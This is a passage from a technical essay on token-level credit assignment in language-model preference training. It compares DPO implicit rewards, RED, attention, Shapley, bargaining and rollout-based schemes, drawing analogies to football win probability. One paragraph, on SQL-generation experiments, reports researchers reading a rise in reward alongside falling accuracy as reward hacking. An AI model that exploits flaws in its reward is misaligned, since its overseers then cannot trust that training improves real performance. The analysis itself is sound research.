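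*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar picture. It shows the token rewards for one preferred and one rejected response, and concludes that DPO is limited in how precisely it can locate preferences. This evidence is no stronger, since it is a single pair chosen to show the advantages of another method.

If the trained model were exactly optimal, choosing the most probable text would amount to searching for the best reward after the penalty. The 2024 paper also tested this with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step instead of one. Keeping five improved the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer, and they won less often. The model's probabilities evidently contain some information about which beginnings are promising,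 but a more thorough search is more likely to find texts where those probabilities are misleading.

### When the wording changes but the meaning doesn't

If the token rewards are changes in V*, their total is the response's score minus V*(prompt). Two answers to the same prompt that a judge would score equally must then have equal totals, even if their wording differs. We can therefore test the token rewards without knowing the right credit for any token. If a model's totals for two such answers differ, at least one token has the wrong credit, though a model with equal totals might still divide them badly among the tokens.

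Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, comparing DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, which computes a score from its internal representation of the whole response. Both started from the same language model and used the same data and loss.

In a small controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit rewards both ranked every original pair correctly. When the answers were paraphrased, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards got only about 2% right. Guessing would have got 50% right, so training had taught the models to prefer paraphrases of the rejected answers.

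A simplified case shows how DPO can fail to carry a preference over to different wording. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred answer and "No" the rejected one, and "Sure" and "Nope" never appear in the training data. Training raises the logit for "Yes" and lowers the one for "No". If the model's internal representations stay fixed, the logits for "Sure" and "Nope" don't move, so their log-probabilities change by the same amount, and the model never learns which of the two is better, however long it trains. An ordinary reward model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if its representation of "Sure" is close to that of "Yes".

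Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token answers and fixed representations. For longer answers, they find that training on a preferred response can lower the reward of a paraphrase, because words that could fill the same position compete for probability. They trained all of the model's parameters in their experiments, so the effect doesn't depend on keeping the representations fixed.

The results were less one-sided with more realistic data. The table shows the share of pairs each kind of reward ranked correctly, averaged over six models with one to eight billion parameters. The chat data contain preferences, and the mathematics data contain correct and incorrect solutions.

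| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

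The first row is probably the most important for preferences. The implicit reward got the order wrong on more than a third of new pairs of the kind it had trained on. In the fifth row, which is the most striking, it learned to rank one set of solutions almost perfectly but was close to guessing on another set. But it was clearly better than the ordinary reward model when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

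They also reject a common explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a puzzle about finding a route through a network, their model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never wrote a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed. A correct answer can become a thousand times more likely and still be too rare for the model to produce.

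### Large rewards for wrong tokens

Database queries provide a stricter test, because a program can run a query to see whether it works. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models to translate questions into the database query language SQL. They labelled a query correct if it returned the same records as a known correct one, so the training pairs reflect checkable answers rather than preferences.

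When a seven-billion-parameter model trained on queries alone, its accuracy peaked and then fell, while the average implicit reward for its own queries kept rising. The share of queries that wouldn't run grew from 2.0% to 19.6%. Liu and colleagues interpret the split between reward and accuracy as reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward it is trained to increase. When the training data also included written reasoning, the reward levelled off at about the same time as the accuracy.

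A simpler explanation for the rising average is that, for text the trained model samples itself, the average implicit reward is β times the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, apart from small effects of the sampling settings. The average therefore rises whenever the model moves further from the reference policy, whether its answers get better or worse, so it can't be used as the model's rating of its own answers.

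One query from the same experiments is harder to dismiss. It wouldn't run, and one of its wrong tokens had an exceptionally high reward even though that token never appeared in the training data. Because positive rewards have a ceiling, only tokens that were very unlikely under the reference policy can get a reward that high. The highest rewards can therefore go to strange tokens that the model has learned to write by accident.

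### Do the numbers settle down?

If the implicit token reward measured a fixed property of a response, further training should refine the reward without much changing which tokens matter. *Se-DPO* tests this by following 200 samples through 15 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 chat preferences. At each checkpoint, it ranks the tokens by the absolute value of their implicit reward.

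Only 56% of the tokens that seemed most important early in training were still in the top group late in training. If that group is the highest fifth, as in the paper's plots, two random selections would overlap by 20%, so the early ranking contained some lasting information.

Earlier work cited in *Se-DPO* found that the implicit reward can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. *Se-DPO* attributes this to early training, since the token rankings become more like the final one as training goes on. This is weak support because later checkpoints will usually resemble the last one more, even if the last one is wrong, and nobody compared the final ranking with an independent measure of which tokens mattered.

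In the second half of training, a token's reward varied most where the reference policy's prediction of the next token was least certain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. In those places, several next tokens are plausible and the ceiling leaves the most room for a large reward. The correlation was weaker among tokens with large rewards, which is somewhat reassuring.

Adding the rewards over longer stretches of text makes them more stable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, trained implicit rewards on outcome scores from simulated conversations, including mathematics tutoring, instead of on preferences. The rewards for identical tokens fluctuated from one training step to another, and words such as "with" and "please" sometimes received high rewards. The total for each of the model's turns settled much sooner. In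 one tutoring example, the turn in which the model asked for missing information ranked highest from step 20 onwards.

We would expect this if part of the instability comes from Φ, because changes in Φ within a turn cancel when the turn's token rewards are added up.

Wang and colleagues also asked three experts to agree on the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The turn totals matched 47 of these 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model that read the conversations and chose directly, matched 58. This is the best evidence here that implicit rewards can find what matters in a text, though it concerns whole turns rather than single tokens. The experts were judging how good each turn was, which isn't quite the same as how much it changed the expected outcome.

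None of these experiments directly compares the implicit rewards with their theoretical values. If the fit were exact, the running total of implicit rewards at the end of a prefix would equal V*(prefix) − V*(prompt). A developer could estimate both values by using a reward model to score rollouts from the reference policy.

Even this is difficult, because the optimistic baseline V* can depend heavily on rare successes. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 continuations score 0 and the other scores 1. The average score is 0.001, but at β = 0.1, V* is 0.31. A sample of 100 rollouts would contain no successes about 90% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. With one success, the estimate would be 0.54.

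## What do other token-level schemes compute?

DPO's token rewards come from comparing two language models. Most other schemes start from an ordinary reward model and either use it to score partial responses or divide its final score among the response's tokens or steps. A few add a second source of judgment, such as people who mark individual steps.

### Scoring an unfinished response

The simplest idea is to run the reward model after every token and record how far the score moves. This is the rule that Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, propose:

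credit = score of the text up to this token − score of the text up to the previous token

A reward model's scoring layer normally reads only the internal state at the last token. Li and colleagues apply it at every earlier token too. Each state depends only on the text so far, so one pass over the response gives all the scores, and the reward model needs no further training. (Zhang's survey describes RED differently, as a separate linear model trained to predict each token's contribution. Li and colleagues train nothing of the kind.)

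Suppose the reward model gives the prompt alone a score of 0.1, and the score changes to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 as three tokens are added. The tokens' credits are the changes in score, +0.5, −0.1 and +0.3. They add up to 0.7, the final score minus the prompt's score. In Li and colleagues' example, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the opening "Yes" gets the largest credit in the answer.

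RED closely resembles win probability added. Its credits have a fixed total, so it meets a version of the sum condition, and they don't depend on later text, so it meets the no-hindsight condition. But the credits average zero under a given continuation policy only if the score of an unfinished response is its expected final score under that policy, and the reward model's training doesn't ensure this.

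The half-time score in a basketball game has the same limitation. A five-point lead is the same whoever plays the second half, and converting it into a chance of winning requires an assumption about the rest of the game. The half-time score does count points accurately, but it isn't clear what a reward model's score for half a letter measures.

The reward model may score unfinished text as a complete response that stops abruptly. A reply that has only reached "There are two exceptions:" would then score badly, even if it is likely to become a good answer. The four-step answer scores about −2.9 with its false claim uncorrected and about 0.2 with the correction, so the correction would receive a credit of +3.1. But the expected final score rises by only half as much if the model writing the answer corrects itself half the time, and not at all if it always does. RED would in effect be assuming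 a continuation policy that stops immediately, as Kang and colleagues did deliberately for conversations.

Li and colleagues show that RED's credits leave the best policy unchanged, but this is no evidence that the credits are right. RED is potential-based shaping with the partial score as Φ, and using another Φ, such as the number of commas so far, would also preserve the best policy.

### What the verdicts leave open

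Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, studied partial scores in a different setting. Some developers steer a language model with a reward model while it writes, instead of training it. For each candidate token, the software computes

log π_ref(token | prefix) + w × score(prefix with the token),

where w sets the strength of the steering. It then picks the token with the highest total, or samples in proportion to the exponentials of the totals. The exact way to do this would use the optimal value V* from the analysis of DPO, which would mean summing over every possible continuation. The partial score is a cheap stand-in.

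Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give unfinished ones any scores and still fit the verdicts perfectly, because the training loss doesn't include unfinished responses. In their extreme example, the reward model gives every unfinished response a score of zero and every finished one its correct score, so steering has no effect until the last token. RED would fail in the same way, since every token before the last would get zero credit.

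The theorem shows what could happen, but a real reward model computes partial and final scores with the same parameters, so its partial scores probably carry some information. Rashid and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They generated text by picking the highest-scoring token at each step, using either a reward model trained on complete responses or one also trained on prefixes. For summaries of Reddit posts, training on prefixes raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.06. For conversations with an assistant, both versions averaged −0.97.

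To train on prefixes, they cut both responses in a pair to the same length and label the beginning of the preferred response as preferred. They admit that people would struggle to compare such fragments, but nobody has to. The label records only which beginning belonged to the winner. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, they argue, the partial scores satisfy

σ(score of prefix 1 − score of prefix 2) = P(a response that begins with prefix 1 beats one that begins with prefix 2).

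This gives the partial score a meaning that RED's lacks. It is a kind of prefix value on the Bradley-Terry scale, where the continuation policy is that of whoever wrote the responses in the preference data. The values may be wrong for a model that writes differently.

One score per prefix also can't generally satisfy the equation for every pair. Suppose that prefix A leads to a final score of 0 or 4 with equal probability, B always leads to 2 and C always leads to 0. A beats B half the time, so the equation requires them to have equal scores. B beats C 88% of the time, so A would have to as well, but it beats C only 74% of the time. The equation is therefore an approximation wherever the endings of a prefix vary in quality, as they usually do early in a response.

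### Sharing the final score by attention

Another approach divides the final score among the tokens, so it doesn't need to score unfinished text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with attention weights. In a transformer, the usual design for language models and reward models, each layer computes a new state for a token by taking a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. The weights in this average are the attention weights, which are never negative and add up to one.

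Chan and colleagues take the weights from the reward model's last layer, at the position where the model reads off its score. They average the weights over the parallel parts of the layer, rescale them to add up to one over the response, and set

credit = attention weight × final score.

If the final score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, their credits are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4. Computing the score already produces the weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

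An attention weight shows how much the last layer drew on a position, but not whether the position raised or lowered the score. The weight also may not reflect the word at that position, because earlier layers have already moved information between positions. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which attention assigns much of the credit for a film review to its final full stop.

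A more basic problem is that Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If a developer subtracts 4 from every score, the final score in the example becomes −2 and the credits become −0.2, −0.4 and −1.4, so all the praise turns into blame. RED doesn't have this problem because it subtracts one score from another, which cancels the constant.

### Shapley values and blanks

Cao and colleagues replace attention with the Shapley value. They divide a response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. For any set S of these units, v(S) is the reward model's score for a version of the response that keeps the units in S and has blank spaces in place of the others. With N units in all, the credit of unit i is

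Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i when the units arrive in a random order.

Suppose a response has two sentences. The first alone scores 4, the second alone scores −2, and the two together score 3. The first sentence adds 4 if it is added first and 3 − (−2) = 5 if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 4.5. The second adds −2 if it is added first and 3 − 4 = −1 if it is added second, so its credit is −1.5. The credits add up to 3, and one of them is negative although the whole response has a positive score.

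The film review shows the same thing. Given the opening "While some scenes were", the model wrote that they were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". SCAR gives "moving" a credit of +4.0 and words in the complaint negative credits, down to −1.8. The reward comes from a classifier that rates how positive a review is, not from anyone's preference between reviews. A reader might well think the complaint makes the praise more convincing.

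The blanks are the weakest part of the method. Cao and colleagues say that v(S) should ideally be the expected score when the language model rewrites the missing units, and that they use blanks as a practical approximation. But training a reward model on complete responses doesn't ensure that it scores texts with blanks sensibly. Rashid and colleagues' argument about prefixes applies here too, since the training loss involves neither prefixes nor texts with blanks.

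Each sentence's credit also still depends on the choice of zero. Cao and colleagues set the value of the empty response to 0, whatever score the reward model would have given it. If all the reward model's scores rose by 1, each sentence of a ten-sentence response would gain 0.1 in credit, and a slightly harmful sentence could get positive credit.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires scoring every possible set of units, which means more than a million sets for 20 sentences. Cao and colleagues need fewer scores because they use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. They arrange the units in nested groups and, when valuing a unit, keep or blank each group that doesn't contain it as a block. The number of scores then grows roughly with the square of the number of units.

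Chan et al. and Cao et al. both treat their credits as potential-based shaping to prove that the credits preserve the best policy. The conclusion is right, because every response keeps its total reward. But their credits for early text depend on what comes later, so Φ is not a function of the prefix alone. This can matter in PPO, which credits a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later. In the letter whose opening and closing had to match, the Shapley value gives the opening half the credit for a match. PPO would then credit the closing with only the other half, although the closing decided whether the two matched.

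### Bargaining between sentences

The non-negative shares that *S2T-RLHF* gives to sentences come from a version of Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain:

1. Delete one word from a sentence, and record how the response's score changes and how the sentence's embedding changes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. Do this for up to three different words.
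2. Fit an influence vector to the results, which predicts the change in score from the change in embedding. A longer vector means that the score is more sensitive to the sentence.
3. Find a positive coefficient for each sentence such that its coefficient times its utility equals 1. A sentence's utility is the inner product of its own influence vector with the sum of all the influence vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.
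4. Give each sentence a share of the score in proportion to its utility.

Suppose a response has two sentences whose influence vectors are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 1. The first sentence's utility is 4 times its coefficient, so the coefficient must be 0.5 and the utility 2. The second sentence's coefficient and utility are both 1. The first sentence therefore gets two-thirds of the score and the second one-third.

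In this simple case, only the lengths of the influence vectors matter. If deleting words from the first sentence raised the score instead of lowering it, the sentence's vector would reverse direction but keep its length, and the sentence would still get two-thirds of the reward. A false claim that greatly lowered a good response's score could therefore receive the largest share of its reward.

A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, again with nonnegative weights. In training, these weights scale the whole response's advantage, within limits that keep any one token from dominating.

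*S2T-RLHF* defends this design as stable rather than accurate. Raters judge whole responses and their verdicts are noisy, so very fine credits may mostly spread the noise. The paper presents sentences as a sensible compromise and says other rules for dividing the reward could replace bargaining. That is a reasonable case for a training method, but it doesn't show that the shares measure what each sentence contributed.

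### Why non-negative weights can't blame part of a winner

Attention and bargaining both fit a general form that Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, writes out:

credit of token t = A × w_t, with w_t ≥ 0 and all the weights adding up to 1.

A is one number for the whole response, such as its score minus the average score of other attempts. Lafuente-Mercado lists several ways to choose the weights for mathematics problems with checkable answers. A token's weight can depend on how improbable the token was, how much the model's uncertainty fell after it, or the absolute value of log(π/π_ref). Multiplied by β, that absolute value is the magnitude of DPO's implicit token reward. For models trained through small add-on matrices, Lafuente-Mercado proposes weighting each token by how far those matrices shift the model's internal state.

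With non-negative weights, every credit is either zero or has the same sign as A, so no part of a response can be blamed if the response did well or praised if it did badly. In the four-step answer, the steps have +0.20 to share. The last column shows about the best that such weights can do, which is to give the false claim nothing and divide the total among the other steps in proportion to their gains.

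| Step | Change in value | Non-negative shares of +0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opening | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| False claim | −0.32 | 0 |
| Correction | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Explanation | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| Total | +0.20 | +0.20 (before rounding) |

The good steps also get too little credit. Together they raised the value by 0.52, but their credits can add up to only 0.20 because no negative credit offsets the other 0.32.

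This limit comes from restricting the sign of the credits, not from dividing a fixed total. SCAR's credits also add up to the final score, yet they can be negative. RED's credits can be negative too. In both schemes, a negative credit is only as reliable as the partial scores used to compute it.

A reader can't use non-negative weights to tell which sentence in a winning answer was a mistake. Uniform credit has the same limit and still works for training, so other non-negative weights may work there too.

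### Separate shares for separate criteria

A response that has to meet several criteria can meet most of them and fail one. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MRTPO, a method that computes a separate advantage for each criterion by comparing the response with other attempts at the same prompt. The rewards come from checkable criteria rather than preferences. For example, a database query has to have the right format, run without an error and return the right records.

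To find the tokens relevant to a criterion, the method runs the finished response through the language model twice. In one run, the prompt includes the information behind every check, such as the required format, the error message and a correct query. In the other, it leaves out the information for that one criterion. At each token, the method measures the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the main experiments, a token's weight for the criterion is

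0.5 + 0.5 × (distance at this token / average distance in the response).

The token's credit is the sum, over all criteria, of the criterion's advantage times this weight.

One of Zhai and colleagues' examples is a query that has the right format and runs, but uses "greater than or equal to" where it should use "greater than". Suppose its advantages are +1 for format, +1 for running and −1 for the records it returns. Uniform credit would give every token +1, including the wrong operator. Now suppose the operator's distance is five times the average for the records criterion and zero for the other two. Its weights are then 3, 0.5 and 0.5, and its credit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 3 = −2. (This leaves out a cap that the method applies when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens.)

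The penalty comes from the failed criterion. Each criterion's weights are still non-negative, so a criterion that raises the response's advantage can't penalize any token. With a single preference verdict, the method would have only one advantage to distribute, so it would have the same limit as attention. It would also have nothing to leave out of the prompt unless someone could write down what the rater was looking for. Zhai and colleagues leave criteria judged by a language model to later work.

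Checkable criteria allow an unusually direct test of the weights. If an instruction requires a response to end with a certain phrase, the program that checks it reads only the end. Zhai and colleagues compared the parts that such programs read with their distances, using 192 responses from each of two models. For constraints that the response satisfied, about 30% of the total distance fell on the part that the program reads, which made up about a tenth of the response. For required end phrases, about 40% fell on 4% of the tokens. The part that the program reads therefore receives much more distance than its length would predict, but most of the distance still falls on text that had no effect on the check.

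### Adding a second judgment

A whole-response verdict doesn't contain enough information to locate a mistake, so some schemes get that information elsewhere, most directly from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label individual steps of mathematics solutions, then used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. A step's credit is roughly the probability that a labeller would call it correct. If a solution sets up an equation correctly but then drops a minus sign and reaches the wrong answer, the first step can still get 0.95 while the second gets 0.05.

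These marks measure whether a step is correct, not how it affects the result. A labeller should mark both valid ways of solving the equation with fractions as correct, but the Phi-4 team's search penalised one of them. Labelling is also laborious. Li and colleagues note that researchers needed a great deal of human work to collect labels for short segments of ordinary text.

A language model can supply the second judgment more cheaply. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, show a model a complete answer and ask for a better version of it, and separately for a worse one. The prompts describe a better answer as helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and a worse one as the opposite. The method then looks up how probable each token of the original answer would be under the two requests. If these probabilities are p_better and p_worse, the token's reward is

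σ( log(p_better / p_worse) ) − 0.5 = p_better / (p_better + p_worse) − 0.5.

A token with a probability of 0.3 in the better version and 0.1 in the worse one gets a reward of 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. Rewards lie between −0.5 and +0.5.

Zhou and colleagues work with preferences, but their two prompts don't include which answer the rater preferred. They acknowledge that the sum of such rewards needn't agree with the rater's verdict, so they keep the ordinary DPO loss and add the token rewards to it with a weight α. A token in the preferred response then gets a push in proportion to 1 + α × reward. Since no reward is below −0.5, training can push a token in the preferred response down only if α is greater than 2. With a smaller α, the token rewards change only how strongly training encourages each of these tokens.

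The second judgment can also come from an existing process reward model, which Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use in a method called P2T. They start from the score that the process reward model gives each step, mostly in mathematics, and spread it over the step's tokens. A token's influence is the drop in the step's score when a meaningless padding token replaces it. Testing every token this way would take one run of the process reward model per token, so they estimate all the influences at once from the slope of the score:

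influence ≈ (gradient of the score with respect to the token's embedding) · (token's embedding − padding token's embedding).

This assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two embeddings. The assumption is safe for small changes, but replacing a word isn't always a small change. The token's reward is then

step score × (1 + 0.5 × |influence| / sum of |influence| over the step).

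Suppose a two-token step scores 0.8 and its tokens have influences of +0.3 and −0.1. Their rewards are 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1 and 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9. The second token lowered the step's score but still gets more than 0.8, because the formula ignores the sign of its influence. The two rewards also add up to 2.0 rather than to the step's score of 0.8.

Wu and colleagues tried keeping the signs, which would have given 1.1 and 0.7, but models trained that way did worse. They suggest that the positive and negative parts may not balance within a step. The magnitude version adds these rewards to GRPO's advantage for the whole response, so it can assign blame to a bad step in a solution with the right final answer, but not to a bad token in a good step.

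Step labels, rewriting prompts and process reward models add a second judgment to the original one rather than splitting it. The result then depends on whether the two judgments use the same criteria. For example, T-REG's prompts treat concision as an improvement. If raters chose an answer for its detail, the token rewards may penalize the detailed passages that made them prefer it.

The table compares these schemes with the change in prefix value, which rollouts can estimate. For schemes that use a reward model, the "judgment" in the fourth column is the model's score, not the rater's original vote.

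| Scheme | Quantity | Baseline | Do the credits sum to the judgment? | Can part of a winner get blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prefix value | Expected outcome after a step minus before it | Value before the step | Yes, minus the starting value | Yes |
| RED | Change in the reward model's score for unfinished text | Score of the previous prefix | Yes, minus the prompt's score | Yes |
| Attention | Attention weight × final score | The reward model's arbitrary zero | Yes | No |
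| SCAR | Average change in score when a unit replaces a blank | Empty response, set to zero | Yes | Yes |
| S2T-RLHF | Bargained share of the score | Zero for the shares; expected reward in training | Yes, before the training adjustments | No |
| MRTPO | Relevance weight × advantage, summed over criteria | Average of other attempts on each criterion | No, they average to the combined advantage | Only through a failed criterion |
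| Human step labels | Whether a person judges the step correct | The labeller's standard | No | Yes |
| T-REG | Token's probability in a better version against a worse one | Equal probability in both | No | Yes, but training pushes the token down only if α > 2 |
| P2T | Step score, increased by the size of the token's influence | The process reward model's zero | No | Only a whole step |

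## How accurately can the value of a partial response be estimated?

A developer can't observe the chance that a half-written answer will win its comparison, but can estimate it by fitting a model to past verdicts or by finishing the answer many times and counting the wins. Both estimates contain errors. A credit is often a small difference between two values, so an error that hardly matters in a value can be larger than the credit.

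### One result for many plays

Measuring a fitted model's errors requires knowing the right answers. For their study of win probability, Brill and colleagues invented a version of football simple enough to calculate them exactly. The ball starts in the middle of the field and moves one step left or right at random on each play. A team scores when the ball gets two steps from the middle in its direction. A game lasts 56 plays, and a coin toss settles a tie. The researchers calculated the true win probability of every position by working backwards from the end of the game. They then compared these probabilities with the estimates of an XGBoost model fitted to simulated games.

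One simulation used 4,101 games, the number in a real dataset covering 16 years. That makes about 230,000 plays but only 4,101 results, because all the plays in a game share one result. A model fitted to these plays was about as accurate as one fitted to 56% as many plays, each from a different game. The 56 plays in one game were therefore worth about 31 plays from different games, which is still much better than keeping only one play per game. The loss was greater with less data, as the 56% figure fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many.

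Shared results also make a model's estimates look more precise than they are. Analysts often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples of the data and records how much the estimates vary. When Brill and colleagues resampled single plays, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling plays within those games raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to draw much smaller resamples, which made the intervals 6.3 percentage points wide on average. They could tune the method only because they knew the true values, and they expect real football to be harder.

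Preference data have the same structure. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons between 500-token responses and copies each verdict to every prefix of both responses. This produces ten million labelled prefixes from only 10,000 verdicts. Rashid and colleagues label prefixes this way, and PPO's value function also learns from one final score per response.

The 56% figure won't carry over to text, where the true figure may well be lower. The simulated ball has only three possible positions, so thousands of games pass through the same states, and each state's estimate draws on many different results. Two different prefixes never become the same text, so a value model for text has to rely on similarities between prefixes.

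The football estimates were most biased early in the game. Brill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because large early leads are rare and partly because early positions are harder to connect with the final result. Rarity may be less of a problem at the start of a text, since responses to one prompt often share their opening words but seldom share later ones. But the distance from the result is at least as great, with hundreds of tokens between the opening and the verdict.

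An interval of 6.3 points is narrow compared with the credit of −0.32 for the false claim in the four-step answer, but wide compared with the credit of an ordinary sentence. However, the interval describes the error in a single value, and a credit is the difference between two values. A fitted model probably makes similar errors for neighbouring prefixes, and these partly cancel in the subtraction. The simulation didn't measure by how much.

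### Who wrote the prefix?

Brill and colleagues show that a model of expected points, which is meant to describe an average football team, overestimates what such a team will score if it is fitted to all plays. They call a team good if bookmakers expect it to win by more than three points and bad if they expect it to lose by more than three. Good teams run 32% of all plays and bad teams 26%, and good teams score 0.7 more points per drive, which is one team's unbroken spell with the ball. The model therefore describes a team somewhat better than average.

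A prefix likewise carries information about which model wrote it. Suppose the preference data contain equal numbers of responses from a strong model, which wins 70% of its comparisons, and a weak one, which wins 30%. The strong model opens with "In short" 80% of the time and the weak one 20% of the time, but the phrase doesn't affect the judgments. Responses that open with it still win 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, compared with 50% overall. A model fitted to these data would therefore give the phrase a credit of +0.12, even though the strong model wins because of what it writes later in the response.

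Rollouts from one fixed policy remove this bias, because the same model finishes the response from either opening. The two openings then have equal values unless the phrase changes how the model continues. If it does, for example because a careless opening leads the model to write carelessly, the difference in value is a real effect of the words under that policy.

With logged data, the developer has to correct for differences between authors instead. Brill and colleagues give their model the bookmakers' predicted margin as an extra input, then use it to make estimates for teams with a predicted margin of zero. A developer could similarly record which model wrote each response. But this corrects only for recorded differences, which don't include the skill of an anonymous human writer.

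Length is a related problem because long drives contain more plays and so have more influence on a fitted model. Similarly, a 1,000-token response supplies ten times as many prefixes as a 100-token one. In football, giving each drive equal weight helps because the teams alternate possession. Giving each response equal weight would limit the influence of long responses, but it wouldn't remove the differences between authors.

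### Using a nearer result

Brill and colleagues also predict the result of the current drive, whereas traditional expected points predict the next score by either team. The stretch up to that score, or to the end of the half, contains 1.88 drives on average, and a tenth of these stretches contain at least four. If the sixth drive produces the score, the plays in the first had almost nothing to do with it, so labelling them with that score adds mostly noise. A play has more chance to affect the result of its own drive. Using drive results also increases the effective sample size, because there are more separate results.

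The disadvantage is that every drive without a score counts as zero, even though losing the ball near your own goal line is much worse than losing it near the opponent's. Brill and colleagues accept this because a play's credit also reflects where the opponent takes over.

For the same reason, intermediate results are preferable in text where they exist. Testing one function in a program is a better guide to the value of that function's tokens than testing the whole program. Preferences usually have no such intermediate result. A developer could ask a judge to mark each paragraph of a letter, but that would be a second judgment, possibly with different criteria. People may also not prefer a letter made of good paragraphs, so the marks may not add up to a judgment of the whole letter in the way that points from separate drives add up to a football score.

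### How many rollouts are enough?

A realistic football simulator would avoid the problem of shared results, because each play would provide its own evidence about what tends to follow. Building one takes a lot of work, and an acquaintance of Brill and colleagues spent eight months on one. A language model can already generate continuations of its own partial responses, so the remaining difficulty is sampling error.

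If a prefix has value v and the developer estimates it as the fraction of wins in n independent rollouts, the estimate's standard error, or typical sampling error, is √(v(1 − v)/n). This is largest at v = 0.5, where it equals 0.5/√n. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so it contains both errors, and its standard error is about √(0.5/n) when both values are near 0.5.

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of a value | Standard error of a credit | Two standard errors of a credit |
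|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (ProbePO) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 529 (the Phi-4 illustration) | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

Statisticians commonly require an estimate to be two standard errors from zero before they treat it as a real effect. By that rule, detecting a change of 0.02 in a value near 0.5 takes about 5,000 rollouts per prefix. A true change of exactly 0.02 would still pass only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 10,000 rollouts per prefix. Values near 0 or 1 take fewer rollouts to estimate. Near 0.95, about 950 give the same precision as 5,000 near 0.5.

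A program can check this many mathematics answers. Judging preferences requires a verdict on each continuation, so valuing every prefix of a 500-token response at this precision would take about 2.5 million verdicts. An AI judge that reports a probability instead of voting would reduce that number by removing the randomness of the vote, but the estimates would still vary because the continuations differ in quality.

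Hu and colleagues show how too few rollouts affect credits by recalculating ProbePO's credits for the cube-path solution and another mathematics solution after increasing the rollouts at each boundary from eight to 32. ProbePO divides these credits by the spread of results in the group, so they are not probabilities.

| Solution | Rollouts per boundary | First part | Second part | Third part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
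| Cube paths, correct | 8 | +0.34 | −0.41 | +0.72 |
| Cube paths, correct | 32 | +0.41 | −0.10 | +0.53 |
| Parallelogram, wrong | 8 | −1.08 | −1.08 | −2.89 |
| Parallelogram, wrong | 32 | −1.37 | −0.80 | −3.24 |

In the second solution, the model sets up coordinates, correctly derives a length of 10, then reuses a ratio from a different point and answers 5. The last part gets the largest penalty with either eight or 32 rollouts. But the setup and the correct derivation get equal penalties with eight rollouts, while the derivation gets a clearly smaller one with 32. The 32 rollouts include the original eight, so an entirely new set might change the credits more.

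Sampling error can also look like a mistake followed by a recovery. If the estimated value at one boundary is 0.1 too low, the part before it loses 0.1 of credit and the part after it gains 0.1. In the cube solution, the extra rollouts made both the apparent mistake and the apparent recovery smaller.

ProbePO's pull towards the average result reduces this noise. With eight rollouts, the average has a weight of 1/3, so the expected squared error is

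(2/3)² × v(1 − v)/8 + (1/3)² × (v − average)².

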